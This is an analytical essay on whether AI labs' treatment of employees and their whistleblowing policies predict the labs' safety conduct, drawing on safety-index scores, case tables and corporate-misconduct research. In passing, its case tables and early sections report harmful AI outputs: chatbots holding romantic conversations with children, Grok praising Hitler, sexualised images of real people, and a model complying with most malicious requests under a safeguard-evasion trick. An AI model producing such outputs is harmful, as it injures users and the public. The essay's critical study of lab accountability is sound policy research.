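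If other Chinese labs imposed similar limits at about the same time, state policy is the likely cause. If only DeepSeek took passports, or if it took them from staff who had complained rather than those who knew the most secrets, its managers would bear more of the responsibility.

DeepSeek's safeguards were weak that year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that one of its models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The US government regards DeepSeek as a rival, so a neutral test would be useful, but the choice of questions alone can't explain so large a gap.

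DeepSeek's travel limits and weak safeguards seem to fit the idea that a lab's treatment of its staff predicts its safety conduct. Its public record on whistleblowing points the other way. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of whistleblowers, retaliation, disputes over NDAs or leaks. Taken at face value, this would make DeepSeek a better employer than Anthropic, which once had gag terms.

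The lack of reported staff disputes at DeepSeek is weak evidence that there were none, because the company is small and foreign reporters have few sources there. Such disputes do happen at Chinese technology companies. In 2021 an employee of Alibaba, which also develops AI models, publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company ignored her complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager and later dismissed her too, for "spreading false information", according to the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders learned of the case because her post went viral. An equally serious complaint about a model's safeguards might never become public.

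### Cases that fit and cases that do not

A lab appears more than once in the table when its record is mixed. "Fits" means that a lab's treatment of its staff and its safety conduct agree, not necessarily that one would have helped predict the other.

| Lab | Treatment of staff | Safety conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Enforced a nondisparagement agreement in 2025 | Allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children | Fits |
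| Google DeepMind | Lifetime clause, still in older contracts | Dropped its weapons pledge and published a safety report late | Fits, but the clause became news last |
| Anthropic | Gave up its gag terms in 2024 | Refused the Pentagon's terms at a cost to itself | Fits |
| xAI | Reportedly monitored the staff who train Grok | Grok's posts praising Hitler in the same month | Fits, but adds little to a forecast |
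| Anthropic | Gave up its gag terms in 2024 | Weakened its commitment to pause | Does not fit |
| DeepSeek | No public record of disputes with staff | Weak safeguards in US government tests | Does not fit |
| DeepSeek | Reportedly limited staff travel | Weak safeguards in US government tests | Unclear, as state policy may explain the limits |
| xAI | Allegedly dismissed an engineer over safety warnings | Sexualised images of real people | Unclear until a court establishes the facts and dates |
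| Google DeepMind | Moved its responsibility team into global affairs | Safety reports published after the move | Unclear until outsiders compare the reports |

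## Comparing the labs by their ratings

Most of the case histories come from labs that reporters already had a reason to investigate. Ratings avoid some of that bias, because the raters ask the same questions about every lab, including those that nobody writes about. Ratings are also numerical, so we can check whether labs that score well on protecting staff go on to score well on safety.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

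The most detailed rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine labs from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that surpasses people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai returned the survey, though Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped its questions on whistleblowing.

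Seven outside experts then gave each lab a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure, because it relies on documents.

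### The three whistleblowing indicators

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The transparency indicator measures how much of its whistleblowing policy a lab publishes, from nothing to the full policy with figures on the number and outcomes of staff reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a policy. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and the company has a broader internal policy for other misconduct.

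For the policy quality indicator, the institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10, using international standards for whistleblowing systems and some additions specific to AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, management of the system, and AI safety. A lab's overall score is the simple average of its five group scores. The leading labs score well on reporting channels and badly on what happens after someone uses one. For example, none of the nine labs scores above 0 for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether the whistleblower has suffered for reporting.

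The track record indicator covers what happened to people who spoke up, along with gag clauses, leaks and resignations over safety. To reward reform, the institute recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases. By June 2026, OpenAI's exit agreements had been public for just over two years, so they no longer qualified for the double weight.

Track record comes closest to what we mean by treatment of staff, but it has no separate score. The experts read a summary of each lab's cases and take it into account when they grade governance. Only policy quality has a published number, so any calculation has to use labs' written policies as a stand-in for how they treat staff.

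### A worked example

The policy scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025. The overall scores and current harms grades come from the next edition, published in Summer 2026. The staff measure therefore comes before the ratings it is meant to predict, although the later edition reuses some older evidence.

| Lab | Policy quality, Winter 2025 | Rank | Overall score, Summer 2026 | Rank | Squared gap between ranks | Current harms, Summer 2026 |
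|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 1 | 2.01 | 3 | 4 | C |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 | C |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 3 | 2.66 | 1 | 4 | B− |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 | D− |
| xAI | 1.0 | 5 | 0.65 | 7 | 4 | F |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 6 | 0.87 | 6 | 0 | C− |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.25 | D− |
| Z.ai | 0 | 7.5 | 0.88 | 5 | 6.25 | C− |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, we take the gap between each lab's two ranks, square it and add up the results, which gives 18.5. With n labs, the correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1). For eight labs this is 1 − 111/504, or about 0.78. (DeepSeek and Z.ai tie on policy, so they share the average of seventh and eighth place. Ties call for a small correction,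 which makes no difference here.)

A correlation between two rankings of eight labs is conventionally considered statistically significant if it exceeds about 0.74. A correlation of 0.78 therefore looks like decent evidence that labs with better whistleblowing policies are safer.

### Why 0.78 overstates the link

Three of the indicators behind the overall score are about whistleblowing, and they would make up an eighth of the score if the experts weighted everything equally. Removing them barely changes the correlation, which is 0.80 if we drop the whole governance domain that contains them and average each lab's letter grades in the other five domains.

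A bigger problem is that some other domains also reward labs for publishing documents. One information sharing indicator gives labs credit for answering the institute's survey, which also supplies much of the evidence on their whistleblowing policies. A lab that publishes a lot will score well on both measures, whatever happens inside it.

The current harms domain is a better test because it focuses on results. It covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents, military use, and protection against users who try to remove a model's safeguards. The correlation falls to about 0.59 when only these grades are used. Two unrelated rankings of eight labs would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in eight.

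Even the 0.59 correlation comes from the gap between three leading labs and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 56. Among the other five labs, the correlation is −0.49. Meta and xAI had the best policies of the five but got a D− and an F for current harms, while Z.ai scored zero for its policy and got a C−.

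Five labs are far too few to show that good policies do harm. National law may explain part of the pattern. China requires labels on AI-generated content and security assessments before release, but according to the Future of Life Institute it has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. A Chinese lab can therefore have passable safeguards and no whistleblowing policy, and neither is much evidence about its managers.

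Anyone forecasting the Summer 2026 current harms grades also had better evidence than the policy scores. The table shows how well five measures from the Winter 2025 edition would have predicted those grades.

| Winter 2025 measure | Rank correlation with Summer 2026 current harms |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability grade | 0.91 |
| Risk assessment grade | 0.90 |
| Current harms grade | 0.86 |
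| Information sharing grade | 0.61 |
| Whistleblowing policy score | 0.59 |

The old current harms grades predicted the new ones much better than the policy scores did. After allowing for the old grade, the partial correlation between the policy score and the new grade is −0.07, so the policy score adds almost nothing. This comparison is a little unfair to the policy scores, because the two editions share most of their indicators and many of their experts. But an outsider in late 2025 could have looked up the old grades as easily as the policy scores.

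The 0.91 for governance gives the most support to the idea that treatment of staff predicts safety, because the experts considered track records when grading it. But the figure for risk assessment is about as high, and that grade covers only how labs test their models. The most likely explanation is that the three leading labs are better at almost everything, perhaps because they have more money and more safety researchers. Experts who admire a lab may also grade it generously in every domain. With only eight labs and so many tied grades, the small differences among the top three rows are not meaningful.

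#### Zeros and missing answers

The institute scores an item zero when it finds no information on it. A zero may mean that a lab has no protection for whistleblowers, or that it has some but hasn't published it. Mistral, for instance, says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but the policy isn't public and the company scored 0.5 out of 10 in 2026. If DeepSeek and Z.ai each had an unpublished policy that would have scored 3 in the winter edition, counting those policies would lower the correlation with the overall scores from 0.78 to 0.66, which is no longer statistically significant.

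Answering the survey can make a large difference to a lab's score. Meta didn't respond for the winter edition and scored 2.2 on policy quality, but it responded in 2026 and scored 4.7. About 1.5 points of that rise came from the AI safety items, where it had previously scored zero. Meta got full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework, although it said it was still developing its protocols for such reports.

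This matters for the one case where the policy scores seem to have predicted later rankings. In the winter edition xAI was fourth overall and Meta sixth, but Meta had the better policy score. By summer Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had dropped to seventh. However, Meta had started answering the survey by then and xAI had stopped. Meta was also the only lab whose overall score went up. Some of the change must be real, since xAI had just been through the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, but we can't tell from the rankings how much.

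#### The order of the top three

Among the three leaders, the ranking by policy score is the reverse of the overall ranking, with Google DeepMind first on policy and Anthropic first overall. This reversal means little, because only 0.2 points separated their policy scores.

The scoring isn't precise enough to support such a small difference. Google DeepMind said in the 2026 survey that its whistleblowing arrangements had not changed since the previous year, but its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Its mark for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators question a whistleblower without learning who it is, fell from 10 in the Future of Life Institute's winter scores to 0 in the summer ones. Its mark for protecting the people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. If Google's answer was accurate, the scores changed because the raters judged the same arrangements differently.

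Anthropic ranks first in the new scores with 5.7, and OpenAI ranks third with 5.4. Across all nine labs, including Mistral, the new scores have a correlation of 0.79 with the overall score and 0.60 with current harms. These correlations are almost the same as before, but they no longer test whether policy scores predict later grades, because both now come from the same edition.

### Good policies and bad practice

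The Future of Life Institute's experts noticed that labs' track records often don't match their policies, and Meta is the starkest example. The institute calls Meta's policy scores "reasonable" but says Meta undermines them by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. That enforcement is better evidence of how Meta treats critics than a written promise not to retaliate.

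One of the 29 items did reflect the problem. Meta scored zero on whether it explicitly states that NDAs and nondisparagement agreements can't stop staff from reporting safety concerns. But that item makes up only a thirty-fifth of the total, so the zero lowered Meta's score by less than 0.3 points. Averaging is a poor way to combine these items because a lab with excellent hotlines can still use a gag clause to silence the people who don't trust the hotlines.

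Google scored 9 out of 10 on the same item in July 2026, and received full marks for protecting staff who go to the press responsibly when other channels have failed. Four months later, its British staff were protesting against a lifelong nondisparagement clause. A policy can protect formal whistleblowing while the contract still forbids ordinary criticism, so an outsider could not have predicted the dispute from the score.

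The prediction works better for OpenAI. In its survey response, the company said that some of its confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure but make exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. It scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 10. In October it dismissed three researchers, two of whom say the reason it gave was their contact with outside safety organisations.

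That isn't strong evidence, although the match is impressive and the institute had published the score in July. The winter edition had given OpenAI 10 for nearly the same item, about six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence for the new score. With 29 items to choose from, we can also usually find one that fits whatever happened next. The event here was a dispute between OpenAI and its staff, which is easier to predict from a staff policy than an unsafe release is.

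### Ratings by other groups

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ranks the companies very differently on its speak-up criterion, which covers whether staff can report violations safely. In it, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on this criterion. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI scored 25%, and most of the others scored 10% or less.

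The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's whistleblowing policy 5.4 out of 10 and xAI's 1.0, whereas SaferAI rates xAI's written protections above OpenAI's. They disagree because SaferAI scored only the companies' safety frameworks. In its framework, xAI commits to protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI puts most of its protections in a separate document. An evaluator who used only SaferAI's score would have rated xAI as one of the best places to raise a concern. A few months later, a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had dismissed him over safety warnings.

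SaferAI's researchers warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, G42's 90% and Anthropic's 90% may not mean the same thing. The researchers propose studying whether companies with stronger commitments also have better documented practices. An outsider would need that comparison before using the scores to predict anything.

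The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to flag risks, rates labs only on transparency. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, sorts six labs into levels. A lab reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how well it works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. In AIWI's undated table, all six labs have reached Level 0, only OpenAI has reached Level 1, and none has reached Level 2. Anthropic probably now qualifies for Level 1 too, since the Future of Life Institute counts its policy as public.

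AIWI's table gives little independent support to the Future of Life Institute's scores, because AIWI helped the institute with its research on whistleblowing policies. A scandal can also improve a lab's rating in the table. OpenAI published its policy after the row over its exit agreements. AIWI describes this as part of a "worrying pattern" in which companies wait for a scandal before they publish. Until Anthropic published its own policy, OpenAI had the best transparency rating despite having the best-known record of silencing people. A lab with no scandal and a good but unpublished policy would have ranked below it.

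Level 2 is a realistic standard. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that found 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. The Future of Life Institute's winter edition ranked Google DeepMind first of eight labs for policy quality. The two rankings used different criteria, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the best policy among AI labs may be poor by the standards of other industries.

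### Asking the staff

These ratings depend mainly on what companies write down and what the press reports. Asking employees would be more direct. The Future of Life Institute's description of best practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But the institute lists no such survey in its evidence for the nine labs, and it sends its own questionnaire to the companies rather than to their employees.

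AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and run an anonymous survey of insiders. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent wrote of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. A lab can score 10 for making its policy accessible even if its staff are afraid to be seen reading it.

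Another respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. If that is typical, the track record indicator will miss most retaliation, because sackings and lawsuits get into the news but dull assignments and missed promotions rarely do.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and does not break the answers down by lab. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are also probably more worried than their colleagues. The answers give good reason to distrust high policy scores, but they can't show whether staff at Anthropic feel safer than staff at Meta, or whether labs where people feel safe release safer models.

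## Employee treatment and corporate misconduct: studies of company data

Nine labs are too few to show whether labs with unhappy staff are more likely to act unsafely, but other industries offer far more data. Employees of thousands of listed American companies rate their employers anonymously on Glassdoor, and public agencies record which of those companies break the law. Researchers can check whether staff complained before the violations came to light. The studies mostly measure what employees think of their company, which is vaguer than how the company treats them and doesn't isolate gag clauses or retaliation.

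### Predicting violations from reviews

*Tone at the bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2022), the study closest to our question, used the wording of Glassdoor reviews to predict later violations. Its data covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, according to the blog post *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

A Glassdoor review has separate sections for pros, cons and advice to management. Campbell and Shang compared reviews of companies that later had violations with reviews of similar companies that didn't, and weighted each word based on how strongly it was associated with later violations. They added up the weights to give each company a yearly score for each section. They put these scores into a statistical model alongside information an outsider could look up, including the company's size, industry, financial performance, press coverage, star ratings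 and past violations.

Some of the heavily weighted words are obvious, such as "unethical" and "harass". Others, such as "schedule" and "Saturday", seem innocent but may reflect pressure to work long or unusual hours. An employee's review can therefore help predict misconduct even if the employee doesn't know of any. In 2012, a year before the Los Angeles Times exposed Wells Fargo's sales practices, an employee of the bank wrote that "everyone lies about their numbers". Staff had opened about two million fake accounts to meet sales targets. The same employee gave the bank at least four stars out of five, so anyone looking only at the ratings would have missed the warning.

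Campbell and Shang tested the model's predictions by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the companies and applying it to the rest. Given one company with repeated violations and one without, the model ranked the violator as riskier 80.0% of the time without the review scores and 81.7% of the time with them. The gain was slightly larger, 2.2 percentage points, for violations that employees can easily see, such as discrimination or cheating customers. It was 2.0 points for criminal violations, but these are so rare that the gain could be due to chance.

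Employee reviews improve the forecasts slightly, because the public record already provides most of the predictive information. A violation this year was the best single predictor of one next year, much as labs' old safety grades predicted their new ones. Campbell and Shang found that reviews helped most with longer-term forecasts, particularly for companies with few past violations. Many young AI companies have few violations on record.

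The study provides limited evidence about harm to outsiders because its main results pool 67 kinds of violation. These include pollution, unsafe products and breaches of nuclear safety, but at least ten concern the company's own workers, such as unpaid wages, unsafe workplaces and retaliation against whistleblowers. If staff complain about their pay and the company is later penalised for underpaying them, both the reviews and the penalty reflect its treatment of staff. The pooled results therefore don't show how well reviews predict pollution or product recalls alone.

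### Unhappy staff and misreported accounts

Accounting fraud avoids this problem because it mainly harms investors. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, averaged Glassdoor star ratings for 3,983 companies from 2008 to 2015, a total of 14,282 company-years. Their main outcome was whether the SEC, the American securities regulator, took action against the company for accounting fraud in that year. They controlled for size, industry, stock returns and several accounting signs of manipulation.

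When job satisfaction was one point lower on the five-point scale, the odds of an SEC fraud case were about 50% higher. Such cases are so rare that this raises a company's yearly risk only from about 0.06% to 0.09%, so an investor who avoided every company with unhappy staff would also avoid many honest ones.

The estimate also rests on only about eight fraudulent company-years in the whole sample, judging by the average and spread that Ji and colleagues report, so two or three different cases might have changed the result. Investors' class action lawsuits provide a more reliable test because they occurred in about 360 company-years. A rating one point lower was associated with only about 4% higher odds of a lawsuit.

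Ji and colleagues also looked at two signs of creative accounting that don't depend on anyone being caught. One was beating analysts' profit forecasts by a few cents a share, and the other was unusual accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the company's business doesn't explain. The table shows whether companies with higher ratings had less of each.

| Outcome | Job satisfaction | Culture and values | Senior leadership |
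|---|---|---|---|
| SEC fraud case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class action lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowly beating forecasts | Yes | Yes | No clear link |
| Unusual accruals | Yes | No clear link | Weakly |

Employees' ratings of senior leadership predicted misconduct no better than their general job satisfaction did, although leadership ratings should be the best predictor if leaders who treat staff badly also cut corners. The two measures may have performed similarly because employees who like their jobs tend to rate everything highly.

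Ji and colleagues attribute the link to what they call a boiler room effect, in which managers who can't reach a target first pressure their staff and, if that isn't enough, falsify the figures. In support, they found that low satisfaction in the year of the fraud or the year before was associated with an SEC case, while low satisfaction in the year after was not. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to such a target would be a launch date that testers can't meet.

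But misconduct can also make staff unhappy. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' state and those more likely to be managers, who are the most likely to know about the misconduct. If misconduct causes the low ratings, outsiders could still use them as a warning sign, but making staff happier wouldn't prevent the misconduct.

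Another explanation is that employees who distrust their managers keep information to themselves, so the accounts contain more mistakes. Ji and colleagues cite Garrett and colleagues (2014), who found that trust in managers went with better accounts, especially in dispersed companies, whose leaders depend on information from below. Ji and colleagues found the opposite pattern for fraud, which was more strongly linked to unhappiness in centralised companies, whose leaders can more easily pressure everyone. Both findings could be right, since honest mistakes and fraud have different causes. But the fraud finding comes from splitting about eight cases into two groups, which is too few to show much.

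Generous benefits don't seem to explain the link between ratings and fraud cases, which held up when Ji and colleagues controlled for benefits such as profit sharing and retirement plans. This matters for AI labs, which have to pay their researchers well however seriously the labs take safety. But Guo and colleagues (2016) found that companies with good benefits, worker involvement and health and safety programmes had fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls. That study measured treatment itself rather than opinions of it, although well-run companies may simply be better at both treating staff well and controlling their finances.

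### Fraud that nobody catches

SEC cases and lawsuits show only the misconduct that somebody noticed. To estimate how much goes unnoticed, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought extra scrutiny to the companies it had audited (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023). They concluded that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

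Unhappy employees may be more willing to report fraud, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so the link between unhappy staff and detected fraud may not mean that unhappy companies commit more of it. Suppose happy and unhappy companies commit fraud equally often, but 27% of it is caught at the happy companies and 40% at the unhappy ones, an average of about a third. Detected fraud would then be about 50% more common at the unhappy companies, which is as large as the difference in SEC cases. The results for unusual accruals count against this explanation, because detecting them doesn't depend on anyone reporting them, but those results are also the weakest.

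In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees were first in 17% of cases, followed by the media and industry regulators at 13% each, auditors at 10% and the SEC at 7%. Since more than four in five of these frauds came out in some other way than through employees, a lack of whistleblowers at a lab is only weak evidence of good conduct.

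Employees reveal a much larger share of frauds when they can earn a reward for doing so. In healthcare, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, they revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. It would therefore be misleading to compare the number of whistleblowers at two AI labs if only one lab's staff could claim such a reward.

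Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed. This figure alone doesn't show how strongly retaliation indicates fraud, because every company in the sample had been accused of fraud. Judging that also requires knowing how often employees who raise concerns at honest companies report the same treatment. If 60% of them did, an allegation of retaliation would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

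### How to read a count of complaints

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, found that companies with more internal complaints tended to be in less trouble. They analysed more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of American public companies, using anonymised records from NAVEX Global, which sells whistleblower hotlines. They measured how many reports staff made, how much information each contained and how often managers looked at them.

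Companies that used their systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% for lawsuits and 20.4% for settlements.

By contrast, companies whose employees had blown the whistle externally went on to face more lawsuits and perform worse, according to research by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal that Stubben and Welch cite. An evaluator should therefore count internal and external complaints separately. A lab with 200 internal reports and none to regulators is probably in better shape than a lab of the same size with five internal reports and three to regulators.

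The most suspicious number of hotline reports is zero. Stubben and Welch met compliance officers whose executives aimed for zero, but a company can easily reach it if staff don't know that the hotline exists or don't feel comfortable using it. AIWI's findings suggest that this is a real danger at AI labs.

However, heavy hotline use may result from good management rather than cause fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were also older and more profitable. Fast-growing companies used theirs less, as did companies whose managers had more power over shareholders. Both descriptions fit some AI labs, so low hotline use at a lab may partly reflect its growth or ownership. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in the finding, and its records can't show how companies without a hotline fare.

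A count of internal reports is useful only if managers act on them. OpenAI's executives reportedly received warnings from two employees months before the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator who only counted warnings would have rated the company higher for them. The labs' anonymous channels are also new, so an increase in reports over the next year or two may mean only that staff have heard of the channels. Even with perfect data, a company that would otherwise face 100 lawsuits could expect about 96 after a large increase in internal reporting. That drop is a good reason not to penalise a lab for having many complaints, but it is too small to help much with forecasting.

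### Advertised values and the case of Enron

Many labs publish statements of their values, which are much easier to collect than employees' opinions. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) found that 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section about their culture on their websites, and that 70% advertised integrity and respect. How often and how prominently a company advertised its values did not correlate significantly with its performance. Any company can claim integrity, so the claim doesn't distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that advertised values didn't match those of the company's own managers.

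Guiso and colleagues used surveys of staff at more than 1,000 American companies, which included two questions about managers' integrity. Where employees rated their managers' integrity one standard deviation higher, profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

Happy, well-paid employees might praise everything about their company, so Guiso and colleagues controlled for answers to other questions, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and still found the correlation. This control could be too strict, because managers with integrity may also take more care over physical safety. Guiso and colleagues also found that employees at listed companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees at similar private companies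 did. Ownership could therefore be a confounder when we compare Google and Meta with privately owned labs.

The study measures business success, not misconduct, and a profitable company can still be dangerous. It supports the narrower point that evaluators should trust what staff believe about managers over what the company publishes about itself. Meta's example supports the same point, because the company scored well on whistleblowing but still took action against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

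Enron, an American energy company, is a well-known counterexample to the idea that good employers behave well. It had a good reputation as an employer before it collapsed in 2001 in one of the largest accounting frauds in US history. *Tone at the Top* (2020) quotes a passage saying that Enron taught every employee to keep in mind "respect, integrity, communication, and excellence". Sherron Watkins, an executive who became famous as the Enron whistleblower, raised her concerns inside the company, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with first exposing the fraud.

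Fraud can make a company a pleasant place to work. Inflated profits support a high share price, which makes employees with shares feel rich and gives them a reason not to ask questions. They could honestly rate the company highly right up until it failed. The same might be true of an AI lab whose staff hold valuable equity and whose latest model is selling well.

Enron shows that good treatment of staff is far from a guarantee against fraud, but one case can't refute a statistical tendency. Suppose 5% of admired employers commit fraud in a given year, compared with 10% of other large companies. Good treatment would then be useful evidence of lower risk, but we should still expect five companies on a list of 100 admired employers to be committing fraud in any given year.

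### From thousands of companies to a handful of labs

Small improvements in prediction help a regulator choose which of 4,000 companies to inspect, but they make almost no difference with only a few labs. Suppose four of nine labs will break a safety commitment next year. There are then 20 ways to pair a lab that will break a commitment with one that won't. If reviews improved the ranking of labs as much as they did for repeat violators, the number of pairs ranked in the right order would rise by about a third of one pair.

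The review method would also be hard to apply to labs. Campbell and Shang could learn which words matter because they had thousands of companies and a long list of violations. Nobody has a comparable list for AI labs, and words associated with sales pressure in a bank branch may not be informative about a research team. Labs may also have too few reviews. In 2015, half the companies in Ji and colleagues' sample had 11 ratings or fewer, so two angry reviewers could change a company's average substantially.

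Gag clauses further distort employee reviews. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement would have broken it by posting a harsh review on Glassdoor. OpenAI's reviews from those years are therefore probably too favourable, and comparing them with reviews of a lab that had no such clause would make OpenAI look like a better employer than it was.

The biggest difference is that these studies count lawsuits and legal violations, whereas many of the safety decisions that worry outsiders are lawful. No agency fined Google for dropping its weapons pledge or OpenAI for reportedly cutting its testing time. A large developer can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework, but it can usually avoid them by publishing a weaker framework first. An evaluator repeating these studies on AI labs would have to record broken and weakened commitments, because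 most of them would not lead to official penalties.

The findings on accounting fraud probably apply best to a lab's honesty about safety. A manager who hides a failed safeguard to meet a launch date is acting much like one who hides poor sales to meet a profit forecast, and in both cases some of the staff are likely to know. If a lab's employees complained of impossible deadlines, it would be reasonable to examine its safety reports more closely. The same complaints would be much weaker evidence of an engineering mistake that nobody at the lab had noticed.

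## Staff surveys and accidents in nuclear power, hospitals and oil

Hazardous industries count injuries, emergency shutdowns and deaths even when nobody broke the law. Many also survey their staff about safety, so researchers can check whether sites where staff are worried have more accidents.

### How researchers measure safety climate

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety in practice. Zohar and Luria (2005) distinguish it from official policy. If a factory has an excellent safety manual but the foreman ignores it whenever an order is late, workers will judge how much the factory values safety by what the foreman does.

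Researchers usually measure climate by asking employees how much they agree with a list of statements. The examples below come from a survey of American nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) and from the staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS), as analysed in *Fear and Futility* (National Guardian's Office, 2023).

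| Survey | Statement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" | Priorities |
| Nuclear | "people are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues" | Managers' commitment |
| NHS | "I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice" | Fear |
| NHS | "I am confident that my organisation would address my concern" | Futility |

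Researchers then average the answers for a team or a whole site. The average is meaningful only if colleagues broadly agree, so researchers also check whether people at the same site answer more alike than people at different sites.

### Injuries to workers

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies from many industries. Across 421 work groups, the correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.39, so groups with a better climate tended to have fewer of them. The correlation was only −0.14 when researchers used individual workers' opinions instead of group averages. One employee's view depends partly on temperament, and averaging removes much of that influence, so a single angry resignation is weak evidence about a lab's safety conduct.

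The −0.39 includes a correction for imprecise measurement, and the uncorrected figure is −0.34. If we picked two work groups at random, the one with the better climate would have fewer accidents about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The link between safety climate and accidents was stronger when the accident figures came from medical and official records (−0.42) than when workers supplied them (−0.21). This suggests that the link doesn't arise merely because unhappy workers report both a bad climate and more accidents. General attitudes such as job satisfaction had a correlation of −0.17 with accidents, so asking a whole team about safety seems to be more informative than asking people whether they like their jobs.

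In many studies the injuries happened before the survey, and seeing a colleague get hurt may well make someone think less of the company's commitment to safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues therefore separated studies where the survey came first from those where the injuries did.

| What staff rated | Survey first, injuries later | Injuries first, survey later |
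|---|---|---|
| Overall safety climate | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Managers' commitment to safety | −0.30 | −0.22 |

Injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, but the comparison uses 21 results in total and the margins of error overlap almost completely. For managers' commitment, the survey scores were the better predictor. Causation probably runs both ways. A forecaster needs the figures from studies that measured climate before injuries, and these are weaker than the −0.39 that Christian and colleagues found.

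Managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of later injuries. The link between survey results and injuries weakened the longer researchers counted injuries after the survey, and the average study counted them for only about nine months. A two-year-old survey of a fast-growing AI lab would probably be a poor guide to its current conduct.

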